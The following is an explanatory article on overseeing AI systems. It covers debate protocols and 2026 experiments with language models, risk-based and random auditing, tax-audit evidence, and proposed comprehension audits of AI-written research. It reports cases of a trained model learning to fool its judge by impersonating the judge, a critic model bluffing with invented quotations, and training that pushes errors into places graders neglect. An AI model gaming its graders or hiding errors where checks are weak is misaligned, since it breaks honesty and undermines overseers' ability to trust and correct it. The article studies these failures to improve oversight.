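The theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average payoff, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part of it. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff according to how often her answers are right. Bob's strategy may need more computation than Alice's, but not prohibitively more. The second part doesn't require stability, so Bob can still limit Alice's payoff when her argument is obfuscated.

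As a result, the protocol rejects some true claims. If the only argument Alice can find for a true answer is fragile, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false argument of the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which are often fragile, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

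The theorem also does not provide a way to find a single flaw among 1,000 steps. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. If Alice splits her argument in half in each of ten rounds and every step is necessary, ρ is 2 and training needs on the order of 1,000 debates, which is no better than picking steps at random.

Training needs far fewer debates when the argument is robust. Suppose each claim rests on three others, any two of which are enough to support it. Then ρ is 1.5, and after six rounds there are 729 basic claims, but training needs only about 11 debates (1.5 to the sixth power). However, the conclusion is false only if at least 64 of those claims are false, so picking claims at random would find a false one about once in 11 tries anyway. This fits Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about which arguments can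 be trusted. The main advance is that a fragile argument no longer wins just because nobody can find its flaw.

The theorem also covers only average payoffs, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right in any particular debate. It assumes that the human judges the final claim correctly. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the method used to construct it requires the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computing also contains a factor that grows with the number of parts, from 64 for two parts to more than a billion for ten.

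The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long texts. They report problems with the incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

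### Experiments with current models

Many of debate's early successes came from experiments in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. In several from 2023 and 2024, only the debaters could read the story they were debating. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when a single adviser argued for an answer in such an experiment, many of the human judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent who can also read the story can quote the missing passage. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

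Three experiments from 2026 removed this advantage. The debaters had no hidden source text, and nobody told them or the judge where an error was.

Elasky and colleagues gave a weaker model a problem and a stronger model's answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic also gave its view. The critic could agree with the answer, so the setup was more like using critics to help human raters than like a contest. They compared this with consultancy, in which only the model that wrote the answer argues for it.

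In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score, which averages its performance on right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The critic made no difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B independently verified the answer in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16 to 31% with one.

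Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which the back-and-forth leads the judge to the error. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that even one of the judges that benefited did much worse when the critic was wrong. They suggest that judges may often accept the critic's opinion without scrutinizing it.

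In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate for its original purpose, training models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge decided. Neither Bob nor the judge saw the correct answer.

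In the baseline, Alice learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held steady near its peak of 74.7%, compared with peaks of 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice with the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

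Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, so extra rounds can be useful in training even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

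The third experiment used human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange of arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

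Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, in which one model argued for a statement that could be true or false, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate was clearly better at changing mistaken beliefs, but its judges had started ten points lower and ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

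Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Companies that want to train models with debate would probably need AI to judge most of the debates, because people can't read enough of them.

### Whether debate has to find every flaw

The strongest argument for debate is that it doesn't have to catch every error. In training, it only has to reward honest work more than dishonest work on average. In writing about the DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a motivated defense attorney who makes the strongest argument he can. Users would see only Alice's first answer, so it matters little whether Bob is always fair. Bob also improves as Alice does, because they are the same model, while a human reviewer's ability to search stays roughly constant.

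*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what debate would have to achieve for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must make it mostly honest. It must then stay honest while in use, and the work must tolerate some errors.

The most serious objection is that obfuscated arguments weaken the second of these conditions. If Bob can find a type of flaw half the time, a model that produces it will lose many debates, and training will discourage such flaws. But if he finds it only once in 1,000 debates, dishonest work earns almost as much reward as honest work. Prover-estimator debate can remove that reward, but only by also rejecting true claims that rest on fragile arguments. Being honest on average is also not enough when a single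 error could be disastrous.

The 2026 experiments provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because none of them counted cases where a debater knew an answer was wrong but couldn't find the error. On a maths problem, Bob can also work out the answer himself and compare it with Alice's, which may not be possible for a research plan. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when the goal was to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, but the test can't rule out that Bob often knew a solution was wrong without knowing why.

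## Audits that concentrate on the riskiest accounts

In a debate, the opponent's job is to lead the judge to an error. Financial auditors have no such opponent and too little time to examine everything, so they estimate which parts of a company's accounts are most likely to be wrong and do most of their work there. This method, called risk-based auditing, works well when misstatements are accidental but less well against a strategic auditee, meaning someone under audit who predicts where the auditor will look and acts on that prediction.

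### From a risk assessment to a plan of work

In the United States, auditors identify and assess the risks of material misstatement under the PCAOB's *AS 2110* and decide how to respond under *AS 2301*. They work through each significant account one assertion at a time. An assertion is a specific claim in the accounts, such as that the inventory exists or is worth the stated amount.

Suppose a phone retailer has a warehouse full of last year's model, and the phones may be worth much less than the retailer paid for them. An auditor who thinks their value is probably misstated can change the nature of her tests, for example by comparing recorded values with recent sale prices instead of asking managers. She can also change the timing, by testing closer to year-end, or the extent, by testing more phones. Under *AS 2301*, the higher she rates the risk, the more persuasive her evidence must be.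 Riskier work also calls for more skilled staff and suitable supervision. She includes these responses in the audit plan. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, planning continues throughout the audit, so she can revise the plan when a test turns up something unexpected.

A small example shows the advantage of concentrating on risky accounts over spreading effort equally. A company has ten accounts, two with a 20% chance each of containing a material misstatement and eight with a 2% chance each, so on average there are 0.56 misstatements to find. The auditor has enough hours to examine two accounts completely, and she recognizes any misstatement she comes across. If she spreads her hours evenly, she covers a fifth of each account and catches about 0.11 misstatements on average. If she spends them all on the two risky accounts, she catches 0.4, more than three times as many.

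Concentrating on the riskiest accounts works only if the auditor's risk estimates are roughly right and the misstatements don't shift to other accounts when she changes her plans. Accidental misstatements don't shift, because a clerk who mistypes an invoice isn't thinking about the audit.

### A game with two accounts

Fraud differs from error because the person responsible may well be thinking about the audit. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in many countries. Its new fraud standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional, and warns that procedures that detect errors effectively may not detect fraud.

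A simple game shows why. A manager can hide one error in either of two accounts. The auditor can examine only one account, but always finds any error in it. An undetected error is worth 3 to the manager in account A and 1 in account B. A manager who gets caught gains nothing but pays no penalty.

Let p be the chance that the auditor examines A. An error in A survives when she examines B, and an error in B survives when she examines A, so the manager's average gains are:

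gain from hiding the error in A = 3 × (1 − p)

gain from hiding the error in B = 1 × p

The manager's average gains from the two accounts are equal when 3 − 3p = p, which gives p = 0.75. If the auditor examines A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, the manager gains 0.75 on average from either account. With any other split, one of the accounts gives the manager more than that.

The table compares this with accidental errors. For the last column, each account has a 10% chance of containing an accidental error. If the auditor misses it, the error costs investors 3 in account A and 1 in account B.

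| Chance that the auditor examines A | Manager's best account | Manager's average gain | Average cost of missed accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | B | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 75% | Either | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 50% | A | 1.50 | 0.20 |

The auditor should always examine A if the only errors are accidents. To guard against deliberate errors by the manager, she should sometimes examine B instead, even though an error there matters less. She will then miss more of the serious accidents in A.

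If the auditor's loss equals the manager's gain, the manager's best plan is to hide the error in A 25% of the time and in B 75% of the time. So even when both sides play perfectly, the error is in B, the less valuable account, three times as often as in A.

This result depends on the manager hiding only one error. If he could hide errors in both accounts and there were still no penalty, he would always do so, and the auditor would do best to always examine A. With a penalty, it again helps for her to sometimes examine B. If each error she finds costs the manager 2, and she examines A 65% of the time, hiding an error loses him money on average in either account (0.25 in A and 0.05 in B). If she always examined A, he could hide an error in B without any risk.

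### Managers who predict the auditor

*Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud* (Bowlin, 2011) tested whether people see this problem for themselves. In a laboratory game, some participants acted as auditors, who divided their resources among several accounts, and others acted as managers, who could deliberately misstate an account. Some accounts had a high risk of misstatement for reasons unrelated to the managers' choices, while others looked safe.

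The auditors concentrated on accounts with a high risk of accidental misstatement and put less effort into those that looked safe. The managers took advantage of this by overriding the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones.

Bowlin also asked some auditors to predict what the managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts, whether resources were plentiful or scarce. In Bowlin's thesis on the same question, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the prompted auditors used more resources in total, and almost all of the increase went to the low-risk accounts. The prompt therefore seems to have worked mainly by increasing the amount of work auditors did, and an overseer who is already using all the available time would have to take time from other checks.

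The managers' behavior alone doesn't prove that the auditors chose badly, because in the two-account game the cheaper account contains most of the hidden errors even when the auditor plays perfectly. Better evidence is that the prompt changed where the auditors looked, even though it was only a question and gave them no new information about the accounts. Apparently they could already reason about the managers but hadn't done so.

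In another experiment, Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson (*Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?*, 2014) found that people in an audit-like role matched their effort to the risk less closely when the risk came from someone's intentional actions than when the same risk was unintentional. Together, the two experiments suggest that people respond more readily to the risk of accidents than to the risk of deception.

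Auditors who do think strategically may also prevent some fraud. *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, describes a study in which managers were less likely to commit fraud after learning that auditors consider how managers might manipulate the accounts or react to the audit. The managers saw a higher risk of getting caught. In the two-account game, the auditor can also announce that she will examine A 75% of the time without helping the manager, as long as she keeps secret which account she will examine this time.

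### Auditors who predict the inspector

Each year the PCAOB inspects a selection of audits, covering about 9% of US public companies in 2018 by one estimate. It has mostly chosen the audits it considers riskiest. In a survey, a majority of US audit partners said they try to predict which of their audits it will choose. Jeanette Franzel, a former PCAOB board member, asked, "what's happening on the audits that partners think are not being inspected?"

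Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* reports these facts and an experiment on Franzel's question. Bhaskar analyzed data from 96 students who acted as auditors for 20 rounds. In each round they had two clients, one with a 20% chance of misstated accounts and one with a 40% chance. They could spend 1 to 5 units of effort on each client, but no more than 6 in total. More effort made them less likely to miss a misstatement.

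About half of the students also faced inspections. In each round, an inspector had a 50% chance of reviewing one of their clients, and 95% of those reviews went to the higher-risk client. Students paid a small fine if the inspector found too little effort, and they knew the experimenter would read out everyone's fines at the end. Bhaskar set the payments so that spending 3 units on each client earned the most money with or without inspections.

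Inspections raised average effort on the higher-risk client from 2.54 to 3.38 units. Effort on the lower-risk client went from 2.40 to 2.27, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The students' judgement about the lower-risk client also seemed to get worse. After each check they received a signal about whether the accounts were misstated, and a warning was right 90% of the time. Approving the accounts after a warning carried an expected loss of 2,700 points, compared with 500 for reporting the problem. Without inspections, students still approved the lower-risk client's accounts after 7.3% of warnings. With inspections, they did so after 15.1%, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. For the higher-risk client, inspected students approved the accounts after 9.1% of warnings.

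These students already had the evidence but failed to act on it. A regulator who looked only at the hours spent on each client would have seen almost no change for the lower-risk client.

Bhaskar attributes the poor decisions to anxiety, which narrows people's attention to whatever is causing it. The evidence for this is mixed. More anxious students made more bad decisions, but the students who faced inspections were not significantly more anxious overall than the others.

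The same pattern was stronger in a preliminary version with 44 participants. In another small study, Bhaskar raised the effort limit from 6 to 7 units, and inspections no longer had these effects. The problem may therefore arise mainly when auditors are short of time, though that is common.

Experienced auditors also respond to inspections. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024), Detzen, Gold and Wright gave 182 of them a planning task. They varied how likely an inspector was to look at trade receivables, the money that customers owe the company, but kept that account's risk of misstatement the same. When inspection was likely, the auditors planned more hours for trade receivables and fewer for other accounts, even ones with a high risk of misstatement. The increase was about seven hours, according to the American Accounting Association's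 summary of the study.

These auditors wanted their work to pass inspection, so they put more effort into the parts they expected someone to check, even though none of them was trying to hide anything.

The American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider more random inspections, and the PCAOB has already added some. Bhaskar warns that random inspections could make auditors more anxious, because they would still fear inspections but could no longer prepare for the likely ones. Random selection works only if the choices stay secret. Several partners and practice leaders at one of the four largest accounting firms illicitly obtained confidential information about the PCAOB's planned inspections, and prosecutors brought criminal cases.

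### What unpredictable procedures are for

Auditing standards partly address the problem of managers who know where the auditor will look. *ISA 240 (Revised)* requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability when they choose what kind of tests to run, when to run them and how much to test. The IAASB explains that people inside a company who know the usual procedures may be better placed to conceal fraud.

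*AS 2301* has a similar requirement. Auditors can meet it by testing accounts they would normally skip because of their size or assessed risk, or by selecting items below the usual amounts. They can also arrive unannounced, change the timing of their tests, or visit different locations from year to year. In the two-account game, these are all ways of sometimes examining account B.

A surprise test may well find nothing, because the auditor has chosen an account where she expects few misstatements. Much of its value comes from deterring managers, who know that no account is completely safe. A firm that judged surprise tests only by the misstatements they found would probably drop them, and managers could then safely hide misstatements in the low-risk accounts.

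The standards don't specify how much unpredictability is enough. In the game, the auditor can calculate that B needs 25% of her visits because she knows what an error in each account is worth to the manager. Real auditors don't know this, and *ISA 240 (Revised)* leaves the amount to their professional judgement. A single token test at a small branch would offer little protection.

The international standard also requires some checks whatever the auditor thinks of the risk. Managers can override the company's safeguards in ways that are hard to predict, so auditors must always test journal entries, the individual records from which a company builds its accounts. They must include entries from the end of the reporting period, when fraudulent ones are common, and consider whether to test entries from the rest of the period. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue,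 although they can sometimes set that presumption aside for simple income such as rent from a single tenant.

These fixed checks limit the damage from a bad risk assessment. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned about one kind of bad assessment, where auditors focus on the risk of error and overlook the risk of fraud. Bowlin's unprompted auditors did much the same.

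### Trained models and strategic auditees

A manager chooses a low-risk account to misstate by predicting where the auditor will look. Training can give an AI model a similar pattern of errors even if the model doesn't predict what its graders will check, because the graders' feedback corrects only the errors they catch.

Suppose a model makes arithmetic mistakes in 10% of its answers and misdescribes a source in another 10%. Graders check the arithmetic carefully and catch 90% of those mistakes, but they rarely look up sources and catch only 10% of the source mistakes. If each round of training removes half of the mistakes that graders catch, it removes 45% of the arithmetic mistakes and 5% of the source mistakes.

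After five rounds, arithmetic mistakes appear in 0.5% of answers and source mistakes in 7.7%. The number of mistakes the graders catch has fallen by 88%, but the true number has fallen by only 59%, and nearly all of the remaining mistakes concern sources. At the start, the graders caught nine arithmetic mistakes for every source mistake, so if they had used those early records to assess risk, they would have had reason to keep checking arithmetic.

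In this example, the neglected errors only remain. But training can make an error more common if it also makes an answer look better. A grader may prefer an invented source to an admission that the model found none. The model's average reward from such an error is then calculated like the manager's gain, by multiplying the size of the benefit by the chance that nobody notices.

There is good evidence that training can favour whatever graders fail to catch. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, for example, models learned to fool their judge by exploiting weaknesses in how it evaluated what it read. But the experiment didn't test whether errors move from a closely checked part of the work to a neglected one, so for AI that part of the comparison with Bowlin's managers is still an inference.

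If the inference is right, overseers should be careful about exempting low-risk work from review. Meta's system allocates review by risk, letting low-risk code changes through without a human reviewer. This saves time if the errors in those changes are accidental. But if the company uses reviewers' verdicts to train the model that writes the code, and people never read any of the low-risk changes, no human verdicts are available in training to correct the model's errors in those changes. Sending a few of the low-risk changes to a person at random would be like sometimes examining account B.

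Anthropic's search for software flaws also began with the files that its model rated most likely to contain one. This makes sense for finding programmers' mistakes, which account for most such flaws. But someone who wanted to plant a flaw and knew about the ratings might put it in a file that the model would rate low.

The comparison with auditees no longer holds after training if the model has stopped learning from feedback and doesn't plan around its overseers. Its errors then stay in the same places when the checks change, as accidental misstatements do, so overseers should concentrate on the riskiest places. But these may be the places that graders neglected during training, which will look safe in the graders' records. A model that does plan around its overseers would be much more like Bowlin's managers, and random checks would remain important after training.

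AI overseers also have options that auditors lack. They can run a model on the same task many times, plant errors to see which ones graders miss, and change the penalty for an error. In the two-account game, a penalty of 2 was enough to make hiding errors unprofitable, even though the auditor examined only one account at a time. But when graders raise false alarms, large penalties would also teach the model to avoid sound work.

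Overseers also know less than the auditor in the game, who knows that there are two accounts and what an error in each is worth. An overseer can divide a program into files or an argument into steps and give each some chance of being checked, but that only ensures that someone will sometimes look in the right place. That person may still not recognize an error of a kind that nobody has thought of.

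## Random sampling when nobody knows where the errors are

An overseer who checks items at random, each equally likely to be chosen, can also draw conclusions about the items nobody checked. Unlike risk-based auditing, random sampling doesn't require a theory of where errors are likely to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of all items contain an error, and an overseer checks n items at random from a much larger collection. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a sound item, so the chance that all n items are sound is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

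chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items contain errors, a random sample of 100 items has a 63% chance of including at least one item with an error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

An overseer who finds no errors can use the same formula to put a limit on the error rate. The limit is the rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

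p ≈ 3 / n

If an overseer checks n randomly chosen items and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the items contain errors, because a true rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

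The size of the whole collection hardly matters. If a sample of 300 changes to a program contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is the same whether the sample came from 10,000 changes or 10 million. The sample has to be random, however. A reviewer who picks the changes that look suspicious may find more errors but can't use the formula, because changes that look harmless have no chance of being picked.

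### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

In a company's accounts, an error in one large invoice can matter more than errors in a thousand small ones. So auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar, rather than every invoice, an equal chance of being selected. They then examine the invoice that contains each selected dollar.

The method dates from around 1960. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells wanted to use statistics in audits but found that the usual methods failed when errors were scarce. Those methods calculate the margin of error from how much the errors in the sample vary. A sample with no errors has no variation, so the margin comes out as zero, as if the auditor had checked everything. Clean samples are common in auditing. Even in 55 sets of receivables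 with unusually many errors, the median share of items with an error was 2.4%. Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University developed a method that gives a sensible limit when the sample is clean.

Suppose an auditor will tolerate an overstatement of at most $500,000 in receivables of $10 million. She expects no errors and wants 95% confidence that the overstatement is within that limit.

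1. The tolerable amount is 5% of the balance. Setting 3/n equal to 0.05 gives n = 60, so she needs about 60 selections.
2. She divides $10 million by 60, which gives one selection for every $166,667.
3. She picks a random dollar within the first $166,667 and then every 166,667th dollar after it, and examines the customer balance that contains each one.
4. If she finds no errors, she can conclude with about 95% confidence that the overstatement is less than $500,000.

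Under this procedure, any customer balance of at least $166,667 is sure to contain a selected dollar. A balance half that size has a 50% chance of selection, and a balance of $1,000 has a 0.6% chance.

Many errors affect only part of an item. If the books show $1,000 but the customer owes $900, a tenth of the recorded amount is false. Errors like this would have to affect $5 million of recorded balances to add up to $500,000, so about half of the auditor's selections would land on one. When she finds one, she assumes that a tenth of the whole $166,667 interval is false, or $16,667. Because she planned for a sample with no errors, even one such error raises her upper limit on total misstatement to about $529,000, which is more than she can tolerate. If she had expected about $100,000 of misstatement, she would have started with about 90 selections.

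The sample can miss understated items much more easily. A customer balance of $200,000 would certainly be selected if the company recorded it correctly, but if the books show only $2,000, its chance falls to 1.2%. A balance missing from the books has no dollars to select, so its chance is zero. The National Academies point out that the method assumes errors are overstatements. That assumption suits receivables, where most errors are overstatements, better than the company's own debts, which tend to be understated.

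An overseer could sample an AI's work in a similar way, for example by giving every line of code an equal chance of being selected. But a sample of the AI's code or reports can't include a safety test that it never wrote or a failed experiment that it didn't report. As with unrecorded sales, the overseer has to sample from a separate record to find these omissions, such as a list of required tests or a log of every experiment the computers ran.

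### Errors that are too rare or too hard to recognize

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. To show that fewer than one item in 10,000 contains an error, an overseer must check about 30,000 items and find no errors. At half an hour each, that takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. If the error rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an error. At that rate, an AI system that takes a million actions a day would make 100 errors, and a single one could be serious.

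A sampled item also helps only if the checker recognizes the error in it. If d is again the chance of recognizing an error, the formulas become:

chance of catching at least one error = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

limit on the error rate after n clean checks ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If checkers recognize every error, 300 checks that find no errors put the error rate below 1%. If they recognize half of the errors, the limit is 2%, and if they recognize one in ten, it is 10%. For a kind of error that nobody recognizes, the checks set no limit. Sampling risk falls as the sample grows, as the PCAOB's sampling standard notes, but a larger sample does not make checkers better at recognizing errors.

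The overseer usually doesn't know d, but can estimate it roughly by planting known errors among the sampled items.

### What random and targeted tax audits find

Tax authorities offer some of the best evidence on how random sampling works in practice, because some of them use random and targeted audits side by side. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS has selected about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, though fewer recently, and auditors examine these almost line by line. Targeted audits focus on returns that seem likely to need a large correction and usually cover only specific issues.

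*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The random audits covered 105,167 taxpayers for the years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report about 4 to 5% of their income, while the top 0.01% of earners had failed to report only 0.6%, which, taken at face value, would make the richest taxpayers by far the most honest.

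Targeted audits contradict the estimate from random audits that the top 0.01% evaded less than 0.05% of the tax it owed. The targeted audits covered 17% of this group in an average year, and auditors recommended $967 million a year in additional tax from it. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed.

Guyton and colleagues traced part of the difference to offshore accounts. When the US government began a crackdown in 2008, thousands of people disclosed accounts they had hidden, and some of them had already been randomly audited. In 98 of those audits, the auditor had specifically checked whether the taxpayer had reported foreign accounts, but auditors noticed a problem in fewer than five.

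This comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, because anyone they had caught would have had less reason to come forward later. But there is a similar gap in the wider figures, where nearly 7% of the top 0.01% of earners appear on the lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits detected.

The random sample had included these people, but auditors failed to recognize their evasion. Auditors also seldom examined the private businesses that produce much of the income of the very rich. When the IRS directly audited a small random sample of one type of these businesses, it found that they had failed to report about 20% of their net income. Guyton and colleagues stress that the weakness lay in how auditors examined the returns in those years, and that random selection can work well with better examinations.

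Including the missed evasion raises the estimate of total unreported income by only 11 to 29%, but it raises the top 1%'s share of that income from 11.4% to between about 20% and 44%. Random sampling that systematically misses some errors can therefore estimate the total fairly well while being very wrong about who is responsible.

### Using random checks to aim targeted ones

The IRS also uses random audits to decide whom to target. It trains its selection model on their results and leaves out the results of targeted audits. A model trained only on targeted audits would learn mostly about the kinds of return that auditors already suspected.

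Henderson and colleagues used past random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always choosing the returns with the largest predicted corrections raised plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of how much tax the whole population failed to pay. Choosing even a small share of the returns at random greatly reduced the bias.

They also propose giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection while giving every other return some chance. The auditor can then correct for the uneven selection by dividing the errors found in each group by that group's chance of selection. Suppose a company has 100 high-risk code changes and 900 low-risk ones. Reviewers check half of the high-risk changes and find 10 errors, then check 5% of the low-risk changes and find 2.

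estimated errors = 10 / 0.50 + 2 / 0.05 = 20 + 40 = 60

Five sixths of the errors the reviewers found were in high-risk changes, but the estimate puts two thirds of all errors in the low-risk group. The figure of 40 is very uncertain because the reviewers checked so few low-risk changes and found only two errors in them.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, also makes random enquiries. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2024) uses them to help estimate how much tax employers and people who file their own returns leave unpaid. HMRC (2026) explains that such estimates help it decide where to focus its compliance work, which secured £48 billion in 2024–25 that would otherwise have gone unpaid.

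The estimates can also correct popular ideas about who is at fault. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) reports that HMRC believes more than half of small businesses file incorrect corporation tax returns, and that over a third understate what they owe by more than £1,000. Targeted investigations alone couldn't support a claim about all small businesses, because investigators choose businesses they already suspect.

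Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024) points out that these people often pay for professional help and spend considerable time gathering documents. It proposes compensating those whose tax bill doesn't change.

### Auditing whether people understand AI-written research

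*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes bringing random sampling into AI companies, where AI now writes most new code. Independent auditors would test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it.

The auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the developers responsible. They would then call the developers to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the developers would explain the design, the code and the results without using AI to produce their answers. They wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. If they couldn't explain the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until they had fixed the gaps in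 their understanding.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers come from the formula for the probability of at least one hit. For example, 1 − 0.75^17 is just over 0.99. The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every failure, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If auditors recognized only 70% of failures, 17 audits would still have a 96% chance of exposing a company where a quarter of the contributions would fail.

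Showing that failures are uncommon is much harder. If all 17 contributions passed, the company could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 16%. Ninety passes would lower this limit to about 3%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,000 hours.

Partly for this reason, auditors would combine random selection with warning signs. They might choose a contribution because it is important or new, or because records show that developers rarely questioned or inspected the AI's work. After studying a contribution chosen this way, they could decide it didn't need a meeting. But they couldn't skip an audit chosen at random to meet a required minimum, and they would have to report the random and risk-based results separately. Without these two rules, the results wouldn't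 support a conclusion about the company's work as a whole.

An earlier proposal, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), relies on ranking risks. Auditors inside the company would score risks by likelihood and impact, identify the safeguards against them and draw up a plan for the board to approve. In the paper's example, the first review of the year takes 100 days and covers the company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, because the remaining risk is highest there. Under common auditing practice, low-risk areas might be reviewed only every two or three years.

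This is a sensible way to use scarce experts on known risks. But if the company has wrongly rated an area as safe, the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Choosing a few reviews at random each year would give the company some chance of finding it sooner and would also test the risk ratings.

### Evidence and objections

Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 public AI projects to find out whether human review is declining. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

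Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of changes.

The share of changes that received any human review fell much less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The clearest exception was a group of 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. Humans reviewed about half of this group's changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, although the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

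Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding. Some of the new code may be simple or repetitive, and automated reviewers may now make comments that people used to make. Public projects may also differ from the private work of leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive and recommend using such measures only to decide where auditors should look more closely.

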